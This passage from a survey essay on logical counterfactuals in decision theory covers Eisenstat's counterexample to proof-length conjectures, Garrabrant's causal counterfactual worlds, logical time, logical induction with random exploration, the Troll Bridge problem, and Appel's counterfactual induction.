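Eisenstat aimed this example at a version of the conjecture that adds the soundness of PA, not just its consistency. For a sentence about a digit of pi, consistency is enough. If the search succeeded, PA proves X. If X were false, PA would also prove that X is false, through a calculation of the digit, and so be inconsistent. Adding the consistency of PA therefore lets one conclude that X is true, again without calculating the digit.

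One commenter at first saw nothing wrong with this. If the agent takes action 1 only when there is a proof that the action yields 10, then a world where the agent takes action 1 must contain such a proof. The commenter then realised that this is the same reasoning from an action to its cause that had made the original conjecture fail, and considered replacing every copy of the agent's code in the universe program with the action. But this replacement misses other programs that check the same mathematical facts as the agent without copying its code, and handling those requires inferring some mathematics from the agent's choice. The commenter therefore went back to the revised conjecture as the best available account of objective counterfactuals.

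That defence identifies a real difficulty. A useful account must connect A() to agent2() in Nesov's problem but must not connect A() to X in Eisenstat's example. Both connections come from reasoning about what the agent's program would have to be like to return a different action. Proof length does not separate them, since the unwanted connection to X has a proof of only a few lines.

Eisenstat later remarked, in the discussion of *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, that there was nothing deep about this example, because it is easy to generate sentences that are hard to evaluate. Sentences that a theory leaves undecided would also work, as would large propositional formulas for which it is hard to tell whether any assignment of truth values makes them true.

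### Influence that runs one way

If the mistake is to reason from an action to its causes, one remedy is to give mathematical facts a causal order, so that changing one fact affects only later ones. In *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, Garrabrant studied what such an order would require. In his framework, a world is any set of sentences in the language of arithmetic, even an inconsistent one. The actual world contains exactly the true sentences. C(φ) is the world that results from correctly supposing φ. Nobody knows how to define C, but C(φ) should contain φ, and C(φ) should be the actual world if φ is true.

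There are two natural ways to constrain C. The first is causal and makes every sentence a node in a directed acyclic graph. If C(φ) differs from the actual world on some sentence ψ, the graph must contain a path from φ to ψ such that the two worlds differ on every sentence along it. Changes can then spread only in the direction of the arrows. The second way is to rank all worlds and let C(φ) be the highest-ranked world that contains φ. One commenter noted that this is Lewis's account of counterfactuals, with the closest world as the highest-ranked one.

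Garrabrant proved that these two constraints are equivalent. Each holds exactly when C has no "nontrivial cycle". In the simplest such cycle, supposing φ makes ψ true and supposing ψ makes φ true, but the two suppositions lead to different worlds. A causal network rules this out. Arrows would have to lead from φ to ψ and back, which is impossible unless the two sentences share a point, and sentences at the same point lead to the same world. Conversely, if C has no nontrivial cycles, one can rank C(φ) above every other world that contains φ without circularity, then turn the ranking into a network.

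Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem shows what this condition requires. Suppose that A() and agent2() both return 1. "A() returns 2" and "agent2() returns 2" plausibly imply each other. This causes no problem if both suppositions lead to exactly the same world. If the two worlds differ on even one sentence, no causal network or ranking of worlds can produce both.

Critics could use the theorem to reject a whole class of proposals by finding a single nontrivial cycle among counterfactuals that everyone accepts. Garrabrant left open whether such a cycle exists. The theorem does not help anyone construct the network. A commenter suggested taking a program that proves theorems one after another and drawing arrows to each theorem from the sentences used in its first proof. This produces a network for the actual world, but with a false supposition added, the program eventually derives a contradiction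 and then proves everything, and the arrows stop resembling the original ones.

Eisenstat described how an agent might use a causal network if it had one. Each point would have a full table of what would follow from each of its possible values, and the agent would update the network's probabilities as it learned new facts. Benson-Tilsen objected that in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, such an agent would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit, even though it would have wanted to commit to paying beforehand. Eisenstat agreed, but he had offered the network only as a theory for the more intuitive cases.

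### Proof length as time

Jack Gallagher's 2016 proposal orders statements by proof length. He wanted a "logical time" in which influence runs only forwards, and treated a proof of length k as an observation made at time k. If φ takes 200 symbols to settle and ψ takes 5,000, changing φ may affect ψ but not vice versa. To deal with contradictions, the proposal uses a technique called censoring, which keeps a possibly inconsistent set of axioms consistent as one draws conclusions from it step by step.

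Demski described a similar picture in *Logical Time*, though he meant the idea as an aid to intuition and did not want anyone to define it formally. If a chess player imagines a line of play, sees that it loses and chooses another move, the player is logically later than the imagined game, because the real move depends on that game. When two agents try to predict each other, each is trying to be logically later than the other. Demski also said that logical time adds nothing formal to an account of which mathematical facts influence which.

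He also pointed out a problem with using proof length as time. A stronger theory can have much shorter proofs, so a predictor that uses one may need only a short proof to predict an agent that uses a weaker theory. Because the proof is short, the agent concludes that the prediction comes earlier and treats it as beyond its influence. But the prediction depends on what the agent does, and agents that act as if they controlled the prediction can do better. In this model, time has two dimensions, the length of proofs and the strength of the theory, and each party can be later than the other in one of them.

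The order also depends on who is proving the theorems. Daniel Satanove objected that Gallagher's proposal assumes an agent that checks all proofs in order of length, while a real reasoner may search in a more directed way. He thought other clocks would probably work as well, such as one that delays every statement of the form a + b = c by one step. In his view, logical time should describe how an agent comes to know theorems rather than be a property of mathematics.

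Eisenstat doubted both kinds of order. He thought there was no fact about which of two unrelated multiplications comes first. Most proof systems do order them by proof length, but the order depends on a difference of a few symbols, which a change of notation could reverse. He saw some connection between being easy to prove, depending on few other facts while many depend on it, and being "early", and he regarded LaVictoire's score as one attempt to capture this. But he thought the available tools were the wrong kind for this.

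An order based on the agent's knowledge has trouble with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see whether the box is full before it chooses. To choose well, the agent has to consider what would follow if a fact it already knows were different. But such an order places known facts before the decision, so the decision could not affect them. Eisenstat looked for ways around this, such as arguing that the agent is at fault for not staying ignorant of certain facts, but found none that survived other thought experiments. He concluded that the agent should be able to suppose that facts it knows are different, which means that its counterfactuals depend on more than its credences. Going further seemed to him to require a richer idea of what an agent is.

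## Logical induction and a variant for false suppositions

An agent with good enough credences about mathematics can evaluate an action by conditioning on it. Logical induction is the best-known method for producing such credences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes the method as a stock market in mathematical sentences.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

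A slow deductive process prints theorems, a few more each day. Every sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence on a given day is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell that share. Traders are strategies for betting against these prices. A trader is efficient if a program can compute it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits.

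Suppose the market charges 50 cents for "the nth digit of pi is a 7", for every large n. A trader can sell one share, wait for the deductive process to settle that digit, and sell another. It collects 50 cents per share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains about 40 cents on average and can repeat this forever. To prevent this, the prices have to approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

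Prices also become consistent with the logical relations between sentences before anyone has proved or disproved those sentences. A program that returns a single number cannot return both 0 and 1. If the market priced a share in each of these outputs at 60 cents, a trader could sell both shares for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. If this happened over an endless series of such programs, the trader would gain at least 20 cents on each.

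Standard probability theory doesn't allow credences like these. If a digit of pi is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, because every statement implies a truth of arithmetic. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A logical inductor becomes coherent only in the limit, and until then its prices can reflect patterns it has detected but not proved.

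Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices. They also prove that a logical inductor learns to predict the range of a program's outputs, estimates its own current credences accurately, and trusts its future credences more than its current ones. But they call the algorithm impractical because it uses its resources inefficiently, does not choose which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. They leave open how to answer counterpossible questions.

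Once the deductive process has proved A()≠1, shares in the rival conditionals are all worth $1, so their prices can't be used to rank them. To compare actions, an agent has to use conditional prices instead, dividing the price of "A()=1 and U()=5" by the price of A()=1.

### Conditioning on an action that the agent never takes

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem once a day and always takes the note with the higher expected value according to its conditional prices. It starts out wrongly expecting the $10 note to pay nothing, so it takes the $5 every time. Its credence that it will take the $10 then falls towards 0, as inductive coherence implies.

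Suppose this price is $0.0001. The share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets 10" can then cost anything from nothing to $0.0001. If it costs $0.00001, the conditional price is 0.1 and the $10 note looks worth $1. If it costs $0.00009, the note looks worth $9. The agent's choice therefore depends on a price difference of less than a hundredth of a cent.

A trader that knows the note pays $10 can't profit from correcting the price. If it bought the cheap share, it would lose its money, because the share pays out only if the agent takes the note. But distorting the price costs very little. Suppose the price of taking the $10 halves every day, and a trader buys one share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" each day. Its shares cost less in total than twice the first day's price of taking the $10, so the trader can keep buying forever. The market's guarantee rules out only unlimited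 profits, which nobody can make here.

A fully coherent prior gives 0/0 when conditioned on an action that it has ruled out. A logical inductor instead gives a ratio of two tiny probabilities, and a mistake in that ratio persists because the agent avoids the one action that would expose it.

### Random exploration and its cost

One repair is to make the agent explore by ignoring its expectations and picking an action at random on a small fraction of days. The traders must not be able to predict which days these are, or the price of the untaken action would still approach 0 on all the other days.

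If the agent explores on 1 per cent of days and tosses a coin between the two notes, it takes the $10 note on at least one day in 200 on average. A trader can then offer a bet that counts only if the agent takes the $10 note. If the conditional price of getting $10 is too low by 50 cents, the trader gains an average of 50 cents on each day that the bet counts. These gains would grow without limit, so the price has to rise, and the agent eventually switches to the $10 note.

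After that, exploration makes the agent take the $5 once in 200 days, which costs it an average of 2.5 cents a day. If the worse action lost $1,000,000 instead, exploring at the same rate would cost over $5,000 a day. An agent can explore less often as it learns, but it has to keep trying the bad action occasionally, and after some mistakes it can't try again.

Exploration can also teach the agent the wrong lesson. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows the agent's usual choice but can't foresee its coin tosses:

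1. Suppose the agent usually takes one box and receives $1,000,000.
2. When it explores by taking both boxes, the predictor has still filled the first one, and the agent receives $1,001,000.
3. The agent learns that taking both boxes pays more, and makes this its usual choice.
4. The predictor now leaves the first box empty, so the agent usually receives $1,000.
5. When it explores by taking one box, it receives nothing, so it sees no reason to switch back.

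All the conditional expectations in this example are accurate, but they describe what happens when the agent takes an action by accident. The agent needs to know what happens if it makes that action its policy. Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which takes the best action only when cosmic rays hit it, has a similar problem.

### A joint distribution does not say what to hold fixed

Even perfectly accurate credences may not determine a counterfactual. Suppose you guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. How would it have landed if you had guessed tails? Most people answer that it would still have landed tails. They change the guess and keep the coin fixed. One could instead keep fixed the fact that the guess and the coin did not match:

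| | Guess | Coin | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | heads | tails | no |
| Keep the coin fixed | tails | tails | yes |
| Keep the mismatch fixed | tails | heads | no |

The second answer is silly, but the probabilities do not rule it out. If all four combinations of guess and coin have probability 1/4, the guess is independent both of the coin and of whether the two match. The probability that the coin lands heads, given a guess of tails, is 1/2, which differs from both rows. More data would not help, since exploration only produces more samples from the same four combinations.

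For a physical coin, we choose the first answer because we know that guessing does not affect how the coin lands. This knowledge comes from a causal model, but a logical inductor provides only a joint distribution over sentences. One suggested rule is to keep the simpler fact fixed, but which fact is simpler depends on the vocabulary. In a language with a basic word for "match", we would define how the coin landed in terms of the guess and the match.

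Before anyone sees the coin, the choice between the two answers doesn't affect a bet on the guess, because the chance of winning is 1/2 either way. The choice matters when the agent already knows how the coin landed and asks what would have happened otherwise, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Nesov's version has the same structure as the coin example, with agent2()'s answer as the coin and its agreement with A() as the match. There, the link between the programs is the right thing to keep fixed, so a general rule can't simply favour the individual fact over the relation.

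### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem is harder on agents that condition on their actions, because the agent's own reasoning makes it certain of a strange conclusion about an action. Demski presented the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credited the results to Eisenstat. An agent can cross a river by bridge or wade through it. A troll will blow up the bridge, but only if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, wading is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10.

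For an agent that acts on proofs in PA, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() = cross: return 10
    return 0
```

The agent looks for proofs of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. If it finds no such proofs, it doesn't cross. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

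1. Suppose that PA proves S, and that the agent crosses.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the agent does not cross. But PA can also replay the agent's search and prove that it does. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves S.

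PA also proves that wading through the stream yields 0, so the agent wades. Yet PA is consistent, and the bridge would have held. In the example from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, PA similarly proves the lower payoff for the better action.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, but not to its choice in this version. The bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, and an agent that relies on proof can't establish that. The agent should be unsure, but it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

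A reader pointed out that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no proof, and that the proof would fail with a different default. Demski replied that one can change the troll to match, so that it again punishes crossing for a reason the agent itself would consider dumb. He also thought it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on a detail like its default action.

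### The same bridge with credences

Demski shows that an agent with credences refuses to cross, even though it should be able to take a calculated risk. If it gave the explosion a probability of q, crossing would be worth 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, which is better than wading whenever q is below 1/2.

He assumes that the agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and probability 0 to whatever PA refutes. The agent crosses if its credence that it will cross is 0, and does not cross if its credence that it will not cross is 0. This version of the chicken rule keeps the conditional credences defined. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the higher conditional expected payoff, and wades if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because its credence that it would cross was 0.

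1. Suppose again that PA proves S, and that the agent crosses.
2. If the agent's credence in crossing were above 0, its credence in a payoff of −10 given crossing would be 1. It would then prefer to wade.
3. The agent must therefore have crossed because its credence in crossing was 0.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, so S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent is certain of S, so it values crossing at −10 and wades. It would wade however small the loss from an explosion. If the loss were only 0.000001, against a gain of 10 for crossing safely, crossing would be worthwhile unless the agent was more than 99.99999 per cent sure of an explosion. The agent would still refuse to cross, because it gives the explosion a conditional probability of 1.

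Exploration does not solve the problem, because randomness is also a dumb reason to cross. Demski links exploration to the chicken rule, which can depend on a proof or, as here, on a credence of 0. A looser version of the rule applies when the credence is merely small, and random exploration does much the same using outside randomness. So the troll for an exploring agent blows up the bridge when the agent crosses on an exploration round, and a similar proof works.

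The result is odder for an exploring agent that uses logical induction. According to Demski, it may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the proof of S and stops crossing. He leaves out the proof for this case.

Some readers doubted that the argument extends so far. One distinguished two meanings of "PA proves S". If it means that a proof exists, an agent that hasn't found the proof may still expect crossing to pay well, so step 2 fails. If it means that the agent's own search finds a proof, the search covers only finitely many proofs, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply. The bounded form in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* can apply to some sufficiently long searches, but someone would have to check its conditions for a market of traders. Another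 reader suggested working through a market where a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. Such a trader could influence the prices for a long time.

A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning may never learn to cross if it starts out pessimistic, because the troll can punish its exploration. But if it starts with a high enough expectation, it crosses from the start and has no reason to stop. Demski therefore doesn't count this learner's failure to cross as a real case of the problem, which concerns agents that become certain that crossing will lead to an explosion, whatever they believed at first. He finds it plausible that learning algorithms would discard any hypothesis that fails at the bridge, but this would not explain how an agent that does use logic should reason.

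### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Demski compares the problem to the "smoking lesion", a standard objection to evidential decision theory in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, just as crossing in Troll Bridge would be bad news about the agent's logic. Both agents treat an action as evidence about its causes. Demski prefers Troll Bridge because he is generally dissatisfied with how the smoking lesion is set up.

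A commenter retold the proof so that it sounds sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it has proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the agent concludes that the bridge would blow up and that it had better not cross.

Demski replied with the example of a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by moving her queen into danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she should not make the move. He thinks she should work out what the move leads to before treating it as evidence about her skill.

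The commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly expect a dumb move to be followed by others. Demski accepted this, but still objected if the only reason to call the move dumb was the expectation of bad play afterwards. By the end of the exchange, he could see a case for calling the proof-based agent sane, since it never takes risks. He thought the agent with credences had no such defence, because it can accept a risk and has no prior reason to consider crossing dumb.

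Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because the agent would cross only if something had gone wrong. But the commenter said that the agent, when deciding whether to cross, should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he was pointing at.

I think refusing to cross is a mistake in the version with credences. The agent aims to maximise its payoff, and with the same troll and a consistent PA, an agent that crossed because it expected to gain would receive 10. The proof of S is valid, but S is only vacuously true, so it gives no information about what would happen to the bridge.

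Proposed repairs bring back earlier problems. Dropping the chicken rule lets the agent reject good actions through spurious proofs. One commenter suggested letting the agent stop thinking when a line of reasoning looks harmful. Demski replied that the proof of S is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its credences were any good.

Demski later proposed separating the agent's counterfactual expectations from its conditional credences. In an ordinary market, a trader can build a bet on "10, given crossing" from two shares. One pays if the agent crosses and gets 10, and the other returns the stake if the agent does not cross. Once PA proves S, the first share is worthless, and the conditional price falls to 0. Demski suggested selling the two shares as a single contract that nobody can split. Even if PA proves S, this contract pays out only when the agent crosses or decides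 not to. A trader who bets on S therefore profits only if the agent actually crosses.

He admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack". It lets the agent cross but does not show that refusing is irrational. A commenter also expected the problem to recur if another system produced the counterfactual expectations. A new troll can blow up the bridge when that system is inconsistent, and any system that resembles logic closely enough may be open to the same proof.

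### A separate market for each supposition

Alex Appel's counterfactual induction changes what traders buy and sell. Appel avoided conditional prices because traders can distort them cheaply when the condition is unlikely, and because people don't seem to reason that way. To judge how a shortage of Estonian timber would affect the price of pencils, people imagine the shortage. They don't estimate the probability that there is a shortage and pencils cost more, then divide it by the probability of a shortage.

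In Appel's proposal, every supposition has its own market. Let Γ be a finite list of sentences, containing the supposition and whatever background axioms the agent assumes. Γ may be inconsistent, but not so obviously that the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone reveal a contradiction. Let R(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from Γ together with φ, and let R₀ be the length of the shortest one from Γ alone. Appel first tried to define the value of φ as

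V(φ) = R(φ) / R₀

If Γ takes 10,000 symbols to refute and adding φ reduces this to 2,000, φ has a value of 0.2. If Γ is consistent and refutes φ, R₀ is infinite and the value is 0, as it should be. But if φ has nothing to do with Γ, neither φ nor its negation shortens the refutation, so each gets a value of 1 and their values sum to 2. If Γ is consistent and doesn't refute φ, the formula gives infinity divided by infinity.

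Appel therefore kept the ratio only as an upper limit and required V to satisfy five conditions:

1. V(φ) is at most R(φ)/R₀.
2. If elementary logic shows, given Γ, that two sentences are equivalent, they have the same value.
3. V(φ) + V(¬φ) = 1.
4. Γ itself, written as one long sentence, has a value of 1.
5. V(φ or ψ) is at most V(φ) + V(ψ).

The limits in the first condition could conflict with the third if φ and ¬φ both had very short refutations. Appel avoids this by adopting the convention that if refuting φ takes L symbols and refuting ψ takes L′, then refuting "φ or ψ" takes at most L + L′. Since "φ or ¬φ" adds nothing to Γ, the refutations of φ and ¬φ must together be at least as long as the shortest refutation of Γ. This requires R₀ to be the shortest refutation of Γ together with any sentence that follows from Γ by elementary logic.

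These conditions can rank rival conditionals. Suppose the universe program pays 5 for action 1, and the agent takes action 2. Let Γ contain some arithmetic and A()=1, and suppose that refuting Γ takes 10,000 symbols, because the proof has to trace the agent's whole run. With U()≠5 added, a contradiction follows directly from the universe program in 200 symbols. So U()≠5 has a value of at most 200/10,000 = 0.02, and U()=5 has a value of at least 0.98. If refuting Γ with U()=10 added takes 210 symbols, U()=10 has a value of at most 0.021. Proof lengths settle the bets, so the agent never has to take action 1.

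### Why the values are not probabilities

In the earlier four-event example, every statement that lists one, two or three of the events has a value of about 1/2. If the values are exactly 1/2, the last three conditions hold. For instance, the negation of a single event is the statement that one of the other three occurs, and the two values sum to 1. Appel assumes that the first two conditions also hold.

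The values of the four single events sum to 2, while their probabilities would sum to 1. If prices were probabilities, a trader could buy one share in each single event for a total of $1 and hold shares worth $2, gaining $1 no matter how the probability was divided among the events.

Appel describes the winning trade as buying the four statements that list three events each, but the trader has to sell them. At prices that are probabilities, those four shares cost $3 and are worth only $2. Selling them amounts to buying the four single events. It is still true that no set of probabilities protects the market, so its prices, too, have to be more general than probabilities.

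This makes the values awkward to use in a decision. Suppose the four events are payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Multiplying each payoff by its value and adding the results gives 1/2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 5, which is more than the highest possible payoff. Dividing by the sum of the values, 2, gives 2.5, but none of the five conditions justifies that step, so an agent would need a separate rule for turning these values into an expected payoff.

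Appel also lets the values break the usual rule that if φ implies ψ, then φ can't be more probable than ψ, though the market's prices must obey it. A long, complicated sentence may be harder to refute than a simple one it implies, because refuting it requires first deriving the simple one.

### The market and its missing proofs

*counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof* turns these conditions into a market. A program searches through proofs and records every contradiction it finds from each supposition, as well as when it has ruled out all contradictions up to a certain length. These records limit which values are still possible. Traders bet against sentences under particular suppositions. A bet against φ earns the price of φ minus the value of φ, and a trader can bet on φ by betting against ¬φ.

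The main theorem states that, for any combined strategy of the traders, some prices leave the traders with no profit under any values that are still possible. The proof looks for prices that are stable in a particular sense:

1. Take any set of prices. The traders respond by betting against certain sentences in certain amounts.
2. Find the permitted prices that make this whole collection of sentences as cheap as possible.
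3. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices are already the cheapest for the bets they provoke.
4. At those prices, no other permitted prices would make the collection cheaper. If every possible set of values is at least as high as some permitted prices, then the collection is worth at least what it costs, and the traders can't profit by betting against it.

A computer can find prices that come as close to this as desired by searching through candidates.

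The condition in step 4 is one of the lemmas, and Appel postponed its proof. The lemma is not obvious, because values, unlike permitted prices, need not respect implication. The argument also assumes that values satisfying all five conditions exist. Appel could show this for the first four but had trouble with the fifth, and asked readers for counterexamples. The sketch does not establish what such a market would learn, so counterfactual induction does not yet have results comparable to those for logical inductors.

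Completing the proofs would not show that the values identify the right payoffs, because the values still come from proof lengths. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, which proposed the ratio score, now has a note saying that its conjecture fails because of Eisenstat's example with an unrelated hard sentence. The same example affects Appel's values. With the lengths used earlier, refuting U()≠10 takes about 500 symbols, and refuting the supposition takes about a million. The payoff of 10 therefore has a value of at least 0.9995, although that payoff depends on a sentence that nobody can settle.

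Eisenstat's bridge is also a difficulty. According to Demski, the problem was originally a counterexample to counterfactuals based on proof length. Let Γ contain "the agent crosses" and enough of PA to prove S. If PA is consistent, so is Γ, because PA does not prove that the agent stays off the bridge. R₀ is infinite, while a payoff of 10 has a refutation of finite length, so that payoff gets a value of 0 and the explosion gets a value of 1. Adding "PA is consistent" to Γ makes Γ inconsistent and reverses the result, as long as the contradiction takes much longer to derive than the safe payoff does.
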